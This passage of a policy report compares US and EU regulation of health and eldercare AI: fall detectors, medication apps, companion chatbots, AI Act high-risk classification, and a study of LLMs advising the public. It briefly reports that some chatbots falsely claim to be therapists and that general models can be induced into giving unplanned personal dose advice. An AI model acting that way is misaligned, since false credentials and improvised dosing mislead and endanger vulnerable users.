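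In Europe, makers usually sell personal alarms as safety products outside the MDR. An alarm would probably count as a medical device if its maker sold it to compensate for a disability, such as epilepsy that causes falls. A simple alarm of that kind could be in class I. If the maker claimed that a wristband could recognise the seizure itself, the wristband would be monitoring a physiological process and would be in at least class IIa.

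Fall-risk predictors are harder to classify. Suppose the fall detector's maker adds a weekly score that uses the wearer's gait to estimate the chance of a fall in the next three months. The MDR's definition covers predicting disease but not predicting injury, so on a literal reading the score might not be a device. Relying on that reading could be risky, because the definition also includes investigating "a physiological or pathological process or state", and an unsteady gait is one. If a physiotherapist uses the score to choose a treatment, Rule 11 puts it in class IIa.

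In the United States, a score for the physiotherapist would fail the first decision-support criterion because the software analyses a continuous sensor signal. A score that used only the patient's age, medicines and previous falls, and showed how it weighed them, might not be a medical device.

| Product and claim | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Wristband that calls for help after any fall | Sold without clearance; legal status not fully settled | Usually not a device; class I if sold to compensate for a disability |
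| Mattress sensor that signals when a patient is getting up | Class I | Not a device or class I, depending on the claim |
| Wristband that recognises a seizure or dangerous heart rhythm | Device, normally class II | Class IIa or IIb |
| Gait score that helps a physiotherapist choose treatment | Device; no class written for it | Probably class IIa |

### The medication app, step by step

A medication app can start with little more than reminders and gain functions that come close to prescribing. Each added function needs its own assessment, because both systems can treat one part of a product as a medical device without treating the rest as one.

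| What the app does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Reminds the user at times the user has set | Enforcement discretion | Not a device |
| Records which doses the user took | Enforcement discretion | Not a device if it only stores and displays the record |
| Warns about interactions between the user's own medicines | Enforcement discretion if it gives information | Device, normally class IIa or above |
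| Tells the user what dose to take | Device, normally class II | Device, often class IIb, possibly class III |

In the EU, a plain reminder has no medical purpose because it would work equally well for watering plants. But if the maker sold the reminders as compensation for memory loss in dementia, the app would arguably be compensating for a disability, which is a medical purpose, and would be in class I. Hardware can also matter, as the FDA puts remote medication management systems (21 CFR 880.6315) in class II. These let a professional set the schedule and release the tablets from a locked unit when they are due.

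An adherence log stays in a low regulatory tier as long as it only shows what the user did. If the app infers from three missed tablets that the user's blood pressure treatment is failing and suggests calling the doctor about a change, it is interpreting the data for a therapeutic decision, which points to class IIa in the EU.

The two systems differ most on interaction warnings. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a case that Snitem, a French industry association, and Philips brought over hospital prescribing software. It held that software that uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, interactions or excessive doses is a medical device for that function, while software that only shows the contraindications in the drug manufacturer's instructions is not. The Court applied the older directive, but the MDR's definition is no narrower on this point.

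An app that finds the ibuprofen label and displays the warning about blood thinners is probably not a device in the EU. It becomes one when it checks the user's medicine list and warns her that her combination is dangerous. Its class is debatable. A strict reading of Rule 11 would put the app in class III because serious bleeding can kill. Under the softer approach in MDCG 2019-11, a warning that only informs the user's decision would be in class IIa. Either way, the maker needs a notified body for a function that the FDA leaves alone.

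The two systems agree again on the highest-risk apps. The FDA's example is software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from carbohydrates, blood glucose and expected exercise. It is a device because it advises a patient rather than a professional and because the decision is urgent. Drug-dose calculators are normally in class II, under a regulation that the FDA originally wrote for calculators of lung-function values (21 CFR 868.1890). A wrong insulin dose can cause serious deterioration within the hour, so the software would naturally fall in class IIb in the EU, though a strict assessor could argue for class III.

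The ladder works well for software with fixed functions, but a language model can move up it mid-conversation. For example, a user might ask whether ibuprofen is safe with her blood thinner, and the app quotes the label. She then writes that she has already taken two tablets and asks whether to skip tonight's blood thinner. If the app tells her to skip it, it has given personalised dose advice that its maker never planned to offer. The maker has to prevent this by design, for instance by having the app refer every question about changing a dose to a pharmacist, and then test whether it does so. Otherwise the written intended purpose will not match what the app does in use.

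### A chatbot that claims nothing

A general chatbot can give the same dose advice even if its developer has never made a medical claim. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, March 2025) tested whether two popular large language models could be induced to give the kind of decision support that a medical device would. The models did so readily across a range of scenarios. The FDA had not authorised any language model for this purpose. Weissman and colleagues concluded that such models would need regulation if they were formally deployed in clinical care.

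The study shows what the models can produce, but device law depends on what their developers intended. Both models are also old now. Later models have considerably more medical knowledge, so they can surely still produce such answers, though their developers may have trained them to answer more cautiously.

*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that general-purpose models come with warnings not to use them for clinical decisions, yet the public increasingly uses them that way. As long as the developer doesn't promote the medical use, both regulatory systems will usually treat the chatbot as a general product.

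Suppose the medication app's maker adds drug labels, tests the app with 500 questions and routes dose questions to a pharmacist. The app may still need review by a notified body in the EU because it advertises help with medicines. A general chatbot running on the same model, with none of those precautions, may face no medical-device requirements. The law therefore puts a greater burden on the more careful product, and some users will ask the free chatbot instead.

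A test based on outputs would remove this difference, but it would be very hard to apply. A general model can answer questions on any disease in any wording, so almost every general chatbot would become a medical device. It also isn't clear what a developer would have to prove before releasing an update. Libraries and search engines also give people information they use in medical decisions, but a search engine doesn't usually take a person's age, kidney function and medicine list and reply with a dose.

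A narrower approach would still rely on the maker's intention but look for evidence of it beyond the disclaimer. If a company promotes its chatbot as a way to manage prescriptions, or builds a mode that imports medical records and comments on doses, that is good evidence of a medical purpose. The American test already allows regulators to consider design and circumstances. This approach would be harder in the EU because the definition of intended purpose refers to the maker's own materials, although those include advertising.

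Some patient advocates want to go further. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of AI companions and chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health. Such oversight would cover the eldercare companion even if its maker marketed it only for conversation.

### The FDA and generative AI

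By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. It had given a handful of generative products "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but doesn't permit sale. It had also admitted some to a pilot programme called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real use without first getting authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone.

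The agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed devices that use generative AI in November 2024 and November 2025. At the second meeting, experts worried about people turning to unregulated chatbots for mental health support. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users reported using one for mental health, and said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. If a companion app told a grieving resident that it was a therapist, it would be making a medical claim on its maker's behalf, even if nobody at the company had approved that statement.

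In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. It proposes judging risk on two scales (summarised in Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). The first is how much the software does, from only giving information, to directing an action, to acting under a professional's supervision or entirely by itself. The second is how bad the consequences of relying on a wrong output could be.

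For the medication app, quoting a label is at the low end of the first scale, and saying "don't take your blood thinner tonight" is in the middle. A dispenser that changed the dose by itself would be at the top. On the second scale, the app scores high whenever the medicine is a blood thinner or insulin. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also asked whether outputs for patients are inherently riskier than outputs for professionals. One good reason to think they are is that a pharmacist is much more likely than a tired family carer to notice an absurd dose. But that answer could call into question the enforcement-discretion list, which leaves drug-interaction information for patients and carers unregulated.

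The FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions count as medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this the critical question for many developers, and adds that the two scales don't yet correspond to device classes I, II and III.

The FDA is considering a testing approach modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge and safety behaviour. The maker would then confirm its performance under realistic conditions, perhaps by running it silently alongside normal care or by having clinicians grade its answers. Lenz points out that this is largely the verification and validation that device makers already do, under new names. More fundamentally, she finds that the paper doesn't explain how a maker should set requirements for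 a device whose answers vary. Test results for the medication app would be hard to interpret until someone decided how many wrong answers per 10,000 are acceptable, and for which drugs.

The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model inside it, so a model's general reputation wouldn't excuse the app maker from testing. To get around suppliers' secrecy, the FDA proposes that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models with the agency. With the developer's permission, app makers could refer to that file in their own applications, which would let the FDA review information the app makers can't see.

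Formal rules may not come soon. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 but issued the important guidance only years later. By November 2026 the agency had received hundreds of comments on the new paper from patients, health-care providers and device companies. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) covers five of the positions. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive, said that most generative tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". For the medication app's maker, staying outside that space in the United States means offering reminders and interaction information and leaving the dose to a pharmacist.

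## When the EU AI Act treats the app itself as high-risk

From August 2028, the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems will usually apply to a medication app that needs a notified body under European device law, adding to its duties under that law. The high-risk category depends on what a system is for, not on whether it uses a frontier model, so a small classifier that scores fall risk can be high-risk while a chatbot running on the largest commercial model is not. Most of the duties fall on the system's provider, which is normally the app maker rather than the model supplier.

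Article 6 of the Act contains the test for whether an AI system is high-risk. Article 6(1) covers products that other EU safety laws already regulate, and Article 6(2) covers a list of uses in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the most detailed reading of both. The Act set a deadline of February 2026 for the final version, but the Commission had not adopted it as of 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The final guidelines won't be binding, though national authorities will probably follow them.

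### Regulated products

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It is a product under one of the safety laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product.
2. That law requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product.

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, including medical devices, radio equipment, toys and lifts. Almost none of those duties apply directly to products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and any AI requirements for them have to come through the product's own law.

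Medical device software is a product in its own right, so nobody has to decide whether it is a safety component. Only the second condition remains, which depends on the device class. The medication app is therefore normally high-risk if it checks a user's own medicines for dangerous combinations, but not if it only displays label text. Whether an app belongs in class I or class IIa now affects its maker's duties under both laws. Running the model on somebody else's servers doesn't help the maker, because the European Commission's draft also covers AI supplied as a remote service or a software update.

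For other products, high-risk status depends largely on the meaning of "safety component". A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Under the draft's broad reading of the purpose test, examples include detecting situations that may lead to physical harm, limiting the consequences of that harm, detecting wear in a safety-related part, and supervising another safety system.

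The failure test covers components sold for purposes other than safety. One of the Commission's examples is software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. If a fault could produce carbon monoxide, the software is a safety component. A smart thermostat that learns a household's routine is not, because a fault only makes the rooms uncomfortable or the bills higher. The same thermostat could count as a safety component if the maker sold it to keep a frail 90-year-old from hypothermia.

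Article 6(1) does not cover a stand-alone companion app with no medical purpose, however much harm its failure could cause, because the app falls under none of the laws in Annex I. The draft confirms that Article 6(1) does not extend those laws to new kinds of product.

### Listed uses and exceptions

Annex III names eight areas, and neither eldercare nor health advice is among them. Several of the specific uses it lists could still apply to a care product:

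- sorting people by sensitive characteristics, such as health, that the system infers from biometric data (point 1(b));
- recognising emotions from biometric data (point 1(c));
- evaluating, for a public authority, who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare (point 5(a));
- assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance (point 5(c));
- classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or triaging emergency patients (point 5(d)).

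A system stays on this list even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission reasons that high-risk systems must have human oversight, so that oversight can't exempt a system from the category.

Article 6(3) does exempt systems that play only a minor part in a decision. Suppose a council uses software to handle applications for home care. The software could be exempt if it did one of the following:

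- a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned application forms into text;
- improving finished human work, such as making a decision letter clearer without changing the decision;
- comparing completed decisions with earlier ones, if staff properly review any differences;
- a preparatory task, such as finding the regulations that apply to a case.

A system that profiles people can never use this exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including analysing or predicting their health or behaviour. Almost any system that assesses an individual resident does this, so in eldercare the exemption will mostly help office software. A maker that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. A maker can't qualify by splitting a product into harmless-looking modules, because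 the draft treats modules as one system if their joint output influences a decision.

The exemption is only for Annex III uses. A class IIa medication app can't avoid high-risk status by claiming to do something merely preparatory.

### What high-risk status requires

The provider's duties concern the particular product, and a company's general procedures for managing AI risks are not enough, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains. The maker of a high-risk medication app must:

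- identify, reduce and keep reviewing the app's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
- use training and test data that suit the app's purpose and represent the people who will use it;
- write technical documentation and clear instructions;
- build in automatic logs and a way for people to oversee the system;
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- run a quality management system, monitor the app after sale and report serious incidents.

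The duty on data would matter a great deal for products that learn from movement. If a high-risk product is for people in their eighties, its maker could not rely only on data from younger volunteers, which is what Taheri and colleagues used for their wrist detector.

The maker must also complete a conformity assessment, declare that the product complies and affix the CE mark. For most Annex III uses, the maker does the assessment itself. For a medical device, the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the assessment that device law already requires. Device law also already requires makers of medical devices to report injuries, so the AI Act requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

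A care home that uses a high-risk system has lighter duties as its deployer. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most Annex III systems. This assessment isn't required for systems that are high-risk only under Article 6(1).

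Makers that follow harmonised standards are presumed to comply, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

### A wristband that is not a medical device

The test wristband carries no medical claims, but it connects to a phone. That makes it radio equipment, and the Radio Equipment Directive is listed in Section A of Annex I.

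Its classifier is probably a safety component, because the maker sells it to reduce the harm from falls and the draft counts a missed detection as a failure that can endanger someone. One could reasonably argue that the Act's definition covers only hazards the product creates, which would exclude a fall in the bathroom. The definition refers to a safety function "for that product", and parts of the draft discuss hazards associated with the product. But the definition as amended in July 2026 requires only that the component's purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people, without specifying where those risks come from, so the maker would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading.

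The second condition is more helpful to the maker. Under the Radio Equipment Directive, a maker can always assess electrical safety itself. It can assess the use of radio spectrum itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards, and otherwise it needs a notified body. Since August 2025, the same rule has applied to requirements on protecting networks and personal data, which cover many connected products, including wearables. Harmonised standards exist for these requirements, but following them doesn't give a presumption of compliance if the user can choose to have no password. A maker that lets people with dementia skip the password might therefore need a notified body.

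Under the May draft, that could have made the wristband high-risk. The European Commission wrote that a product stays in the category even if its maker can avoid assessment by a notified body by applying standards. The draft set aside radio interference and similar matters because they go beyond "health, safety and fundamental rights", but that reason doesn't apply to privacy, which is a fundamental right.

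In July the European Union's Digital Omnibus added a more generous rule, Article 6(1c), under which a third-party assessment doesn't count if the law requires it solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. The article gives radio spectrum and interference as its main examples, but its wording also covers privacy. Cybersecurity is a slightly harder case, because an intruder could silence the alarm and leave the wearer without help. But the directive's cybersecurity requirements protect networks, personal data and money, not the wearer's physical safety. The wristband is therefore very probably not high-risk.

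The privacy question may also become irrelevant before Article 6(1) applies. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, is due to take over these requirements in December 2027 and is not listed in Annex I.

### Gait scores and moods

The weekly fall-risk score based on the wearer's gait is probably a class IIa device if a physiotherapist uses it to choose treatment, which would make it high-risk under Article 6(1). A maker might hope to avoid this by selling the score as general information with no medical purpose.

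One example in the Commission's draft is a system that records how patients walk, infers health data from their gait and sorts them into early or advanced stages of disease. The Commission treats this as biometric categorisation under point 1(b), whether or not the system is a medical device. The AI Act defines biometric data more widely than EU data protection law does, covering any processed data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, not only data used to identify them.

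A fall-risk score is close to this example. A high risk of falling is information about someone's health, and a label such as "high risk" puts that person in a category. The maker could argue that a bare percentage is not a category, but that argument would fail if the app showed the number in red, amber or green. The score is also profiling, so the maker can't use the Article 6(3) exemption. If the final guidelines keep the example, most gait scores will be high-risk from December 2027. A score sold to health insurers for setting premiums would also be high-risk under point 5(c).

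Ordinary fall detection is different because it classifies an event rather than assigning the wearer to a group. It labels the last 15 seconds as "fall" or "no fall".

Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they apply harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements. The only standard published so far concerns quality management, which is a separate duty. Unless suitable standards or specifications are published in time, the maker of a gait score that isn't a medical device will need a notified body to assess it, which could be expensive.

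The European Commission writes that language-based AI companions are not high-risk as such, but may be if their makers intend them to infer emotions from voice or video. Inferring emotions from typed text doesn't count, because text is not biometric data. Point 1(c) therefore covers a companion that detects sadness in a resident's voice, but not one that only detects that she has written about feeling lonely. Tiredness and pain are physical states, not emotions, so a companion could report to her family that she sounds tired without falling under point 1(c).

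The classification does not depend on who receives the result. The draft's examples include a smartwatch that infers whether its wearer is happy, sad or bored and shows this only to her. That watch would be high-risk, but a fall-detection wristband probably would not be, even though its failure could leave someone on the floor overnight. This difference follows from the Act's concern with intrusive and unreliable uses of biometric data, but it is hard to defend as a ranking of physical danger.

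### Alarm centres that rank calls

An alarm centre might use software to listen to incoming calls from wristbands and move the most urgent to the front of the queue. If a public emergency centre did this, the software would clearly be high-risk under point 5(d). The draft includes software that marks waiting calls as life-threatening, even if a human operator decides what to do next. Software that only transcribes a caller's words is outside the listed use because it doesn't evaluate the call.

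Point 5(d) applies less clearly to private alarm centres. The Act doesn't define an emergency call, and the Commission looks to EU telecoms law for guidance. Under that law, an emergency communication goes to a centre run by a public authority or by a private organisation that the member state recognises. A company that answers pendant alarms and rings 112 when necessary may not have that recognition. Its ranking software could then fall outside point 5(d)'s emergency-call provision, even though a wrong ranking could be just as dangerous.

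The company would have a weaker case if its software also decided when to send an ambulance, because the same point lists dispatching emergency services as a separate use. National law determines which services count, so a centre that sends its own carers might be treated differently in different countries.

A wristband that dials 112 by itself is probably outside point 5(d), because it reports that someone may need help and the public operator decides whether to send help. The draft covers such alerting systems only if their makers specifically intend them to decide when or where to dispatch help. But it also lists chatbots that trigger emergency medical services in medical institutions, which could include a companion chatbot in a nursing home with medical staff.

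### Deciding who gets publicly funded care

Germany's long-term care insurance sorts applicants into five care grades, which determine how much support they receive. Software that proposed a grade from an applicant's mobility, memory and daily needs would be high-risk under point 5(a), even if an official approved every grade. Calling the software preparatory would not exempt it, because evaluating someone's health and abilities is profiling.

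Point 5(a) also covers private companies that act on behalf of a public authority. According to the European Commission, a company does so if the authority has delegated an activity to it or asked for its support in specific cases. This would include a contractor that assesses applicants for a council, but not a private care home that uses similar software to choose among residents who pay their own fees, because the home acts for itself.

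The companion could enter this category if its maker changes how it sells the data, even if the model and code stay the same. At first the companion might report a resident's sleep and activity only to her family. If the maker then offers the same reports to councils for deciding whether she still needs ten hours of help a week, the companion's intended purpose includes evaluating eligibility.

### Care robots

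Suppose a robot carries drinks and laundry around a care home, and a vision system stops it when someone steps into its path. The vision system is a safety component. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires a third-party assessment for certain safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning. Makers may dispute whether this requirement covers a model that stops learning before sale. If it does, the robot meets both conditions of Article 6(1).

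The Digital Omnibus nevertheless removed most of the consequences by moving machinery from Section A to Section B. The robot can still be classified as high-risk, but the AI Act's main duties no longer apply to it directly. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments under the two laws.

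AI requirements will return through the Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add them by delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and serious incidents. The EU's list of what to carry over omits Articles 25 and 26. The robot's maker may therefore lack the written agreement with its AI supplier that Article 25(4) would have required, and the care home will not have a deployer's duties under Article 26 for the robot.

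The move doesn't cover every robot in a care home. A robot that lifts a disabled resident out of bed may be a medical device because it compensates for a disability. If device law requires a notified body to assess that robot, the AI Act still applies to it in full. A companion robot that infers sadness from a resident's voice would still have to comply with the rules on emotion recognition in Annex III.

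### Giving a chatbot a medical purpose

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system without developing any AI. Under Article 25(1)(c), this happens when it changes the intended purpose of an AI system already on the market, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose a small firm licenses a finished general chatbot, calls it PillGuide and advertises it for checking whether an older person's medicines are safe together. This gives the chatbot a medical purpose it didn't have before, so PillGuide will probably be high-risk from August 2028. The firm replaces the original developer as provider of that system and has all the provider's duties, even if it changed only the name and the website.

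The maker of the test medication app is a provider even without Article 25(1)(c), because it builds the system and sells it under its own name. The article matters more for companies that think of themselves as users. Data Protection Report warns that an organisation can take on a provider's duties by using an off-the-shelf generative tool for a high-risk purpose. A care-home group that set up a general chatbot to check its residents' prescriptions could take on those duties, although a nurse who asks it one question has hardly changed its intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify the distinction.

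A care-home group also becomes the provider of a high-risk gait system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it, for example by retraining it for a new group of residents. In the first case, a contract can allocate the duties differently.

The chatbot's developer can't rely on its terms of service alone to stay out of the high-risk category. The European Commission considers it insufficient to exclude high-risk uses in a clause if the advertising, examples or general presentation promote them. A developer would get little protection from terms that prohibit emotion recognition if it then demonstrates how well its voice assistant senses loneliness.

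The draft goes further for systems that their makers present as useful for almost anything. If the provider doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. This is a bold reading, because the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and a provider hardly specifies a use by failing to mention it. The reading probably wouldn't make a general chatbot high-risk merely for answering questions about medicines, because Article 6(1) applies only if the chatbot is a medical device, and device law has its own test of intended purpose. It could matter for Annex III uses, such as inferring a caller's emotions.

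### What changed in July 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the first high-risk duties when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to apply. Legislators delayed them mainly because the standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Subject | Original AI Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
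| Annex I products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| "Safety function" | No definition | A purpose of preventing or reducing risks to people or property |
| Third-party checks unrelated to health and safety | Could make a product high-risk | Do not count |
| Machinery | Section A | Section B |
| Medical devices | Section A | Section A, with a power to limit duplicated duties |

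The Omnibus fixes the new dates regardless of when the standards appear, so Legal 500 advises companies not to plan for a further extension. However, the Omnibus doesn't specify which date applies to a product that falls within both parts of Article 6. For example, a gait score that is both a class IIa device and a biometric system might have to comply from December 2027 or from August 2028. The Omnibus does specify that such a product follows the assessment procedure in device law.

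The narrower definition of a safety component will probably change little for care products. Article 6(1a) now excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience, user assistance or efficiency, but Article 6(1b) reverses that exclusion if the component's failure would endanger health and safety. In its May draft, the Commission had already interpreted the old definition in much the same way. Article 6(1c), which concerns the assessment, matters most for the wristband.

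A high-risk system that reaches the market before the Act's duties for it take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a manufacturer can keep selling identical units after the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities, such as software that proposes care grades, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

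This exemption helps the maker of a physical device more than it helps an app maker that depends on a model supplier. Suppose the medication app goes on sale in early 2028 and the supplier retires its model a year later. The app maker then has to switch to a new model, which may interpret questions and write answers quite differently. That looks like a significant change in design, so the supplier's decision could end the app's exemption.

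The Omnibus also made compliance somewhat easier. Small companies can use a simplified form for their technical documentation and simplify parts of their quality management system. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices can also assess the AI requirements if their competence has been checked, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. An app maker should ask its notified body early whether it plans to apply, so that it doesn't find out after the deadline that the body had not.

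### Should device law be enough?

MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, has long wanted manufacturers to deal with AI through device law alone. Its case is strongest where device law and the AI Act require nearly the same work. A class IIa app already needs a risk management system, technical documentation, clinical evidence, monitoring after sale and an assessment by a notified body. If the app must also satisfy the AI Act, with its different terms and deadlines, its maker may spend months rearranging evidence without making the app any safer, and a small company may decide to launch in the United States first.

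Consumer groups, including the European organisation BEUC, have opposed taking medical AI out of the Act's high-risk rules. They mainly object that device law was written for products in general and gives less attention to problems specific to AI, such as biased training data. A recital in the Omnibus supports part of this argument, stating that the AI Act covers bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency, and complements product law without duplicating it.

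Article 2(13), which the Omnibus added, is a compromise between these positions. Medical devices stay in Section A, but the Commission can limit particular duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a product's own law protects people at least as well. The limits must not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the delegated acts that set these limits, and Parliament or the Council can block them. The case for a limit is much stronger for some duties than for others.

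| AI Act duty | Nearest duty in device law | Case for a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Risk management over the device's whole life | Strong for health and safety, weaker for fundamental rights |
| Quality management | Quality management system | Strong |
| Technical documentation | Technical documentation | Strong, if details of the model and data remain |
| Suitable, representative data | Clinical evaluation of the finished device | Weak |
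| Automatic logs | No general equivalent | Weak |
| Human oversight | Rules on safe design and use | Partial |

The requirement for representative data is the hardest of these to judge. Manufacturers already have to show that a device performs as intended for its patients, so a good clinical evaluation should reveal that a gait score works badly for people who use walking frames. But an evaluation may miss this if it includes only a few such people and reports one average for everybody. The AI Act requires the manufacturer to look for the gap in the data itself, before the evaluation. This adds to the existing checks, whereas a second risk file would mostly add paperwork. Limiting duties one at a time is therefore better than exempting medical devices altogether, provided the Commission meets its deadline.

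The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how manufacturers can combine the two sets of duties. This deadline and the one for delegated acts each leave device makers about a year to adjust before August 2028.

### The proposal to move medical devices

In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the EU's medical-device regulations (COM(2025) 1023). The proposal would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as the Omnibus later did with machinery. The Act's high-risk duties would then no longer apply directly to medical devices, and any AI-specific requirements would have to come through device law.

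The same proposal would rewrite Rule 11 so that software starts in class I and moves to a higher class according to how serious the patient's situation is. This could matter more to app makers than the move to Section B. Class I software normally needs no notified body, so it doesn't meet the second condition of Article 6(1), whichever section medical devices are in.

The effect on the medication app would depend on the medicines it covers. An app that warned about mild interactions between hay-fever tablets and sleeping aids might qualify for a lower class. Apps that warn about blood thinners or calculate insulin doses would probably stay in the higher classes, and so remain high-risk unless the move to Section B also became law.

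COM(2025) 1023, which would move medical devices out of Section A, was still a proposal in early December 2026. The Omnibus left the devices in Section A seven months after the Commission published that proposal, and Legal 500's November account still lists them among the products that must comply from August 2028. Parliament and the Council could still accept the move, but a manufacturer that stops preparing now would be relying on a change that hasn't been adopted.

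Even if the proposal passes unchanged, it may not free every medical AI system from the high-risk duties. Section B limits the duties of systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), but the proposal would leave biometric categorisation in Annex III. If the final guidelines keep the example of inferring disease from gait, a physiotherapist's fall-risk score could remain high-risk under point 1(b) of that annex, even after most other medical software had left the high-risk category.

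## How frontier rules and health-software rules differ

Frontier developers can meet all their legal duties without testing any drug doses, while makers of medication apps have no legal duty to consider whether the model they use could help someone build a weapon. In the table, "health-software rules" means medical-device law and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

| | Frontier rules | Health-software rules |
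|---|---|---|
| Subject | The model and the company that trained it | The finished product and the company that sells it |
| Trigger | Training computation, plus revenue for the heavier American duties | Intended purpose and risk class |
| Harm that counts | Mainly catastrophic or systemic harm | Injury to a single person |
| Evidence before sale | The developer's own risk assessment, partly published; no approval | Proof that the product works for its purpose; outside review above the lowest classes |
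| Control of changes | A new report for a new or substantially modified model | Fresh review of important changes, unless the maker agreed them in advance |
| Incident reports | Few triggers in the states, more in the EU; 24 hours to 15 days | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions; 2 to 30 days |

The rows on harm and evidence are closely connected. *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (2026) explains that device regulators call a product safe when its benefits outweigh its risks, while patients often expect no risk. To show that benefits outweigh risks, a maker needs evidence about particular patients and a particular use. Frontier developers have to assess severe risks and publish some of their findings, but they don't have to show that their models benefit anybody or get an authority's approval before release.

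### Does testing the model show that the app is safe?

Frontier safety tests focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a good result is very little evidence that a model handles medicines well. Many suppliers also test medical knowledge, but even a model with excellent medical knowledge may not help the person using the app.

The best evidence for this comes from a randomized study led from Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 British adults to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group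 used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the people using the models, and did about equally well at choosing a response.

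In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, well below their score when tested alone. One reason is that people left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. More knowledge was lost after the models had mentioned a relevant condition. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

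The usual substitutes for testing with people did not predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80% on relevant medical exam questions while people using it scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their scores in a given scenario were also unrelated to real people's scores in it. An app maker that tests its product on simulated users may therefore overestimate how well it works and look for problems in the wrong places.

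The study's participants were not ill, and people with real chest pain might read the answers more carefully or less carefully than they did. The three models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit.

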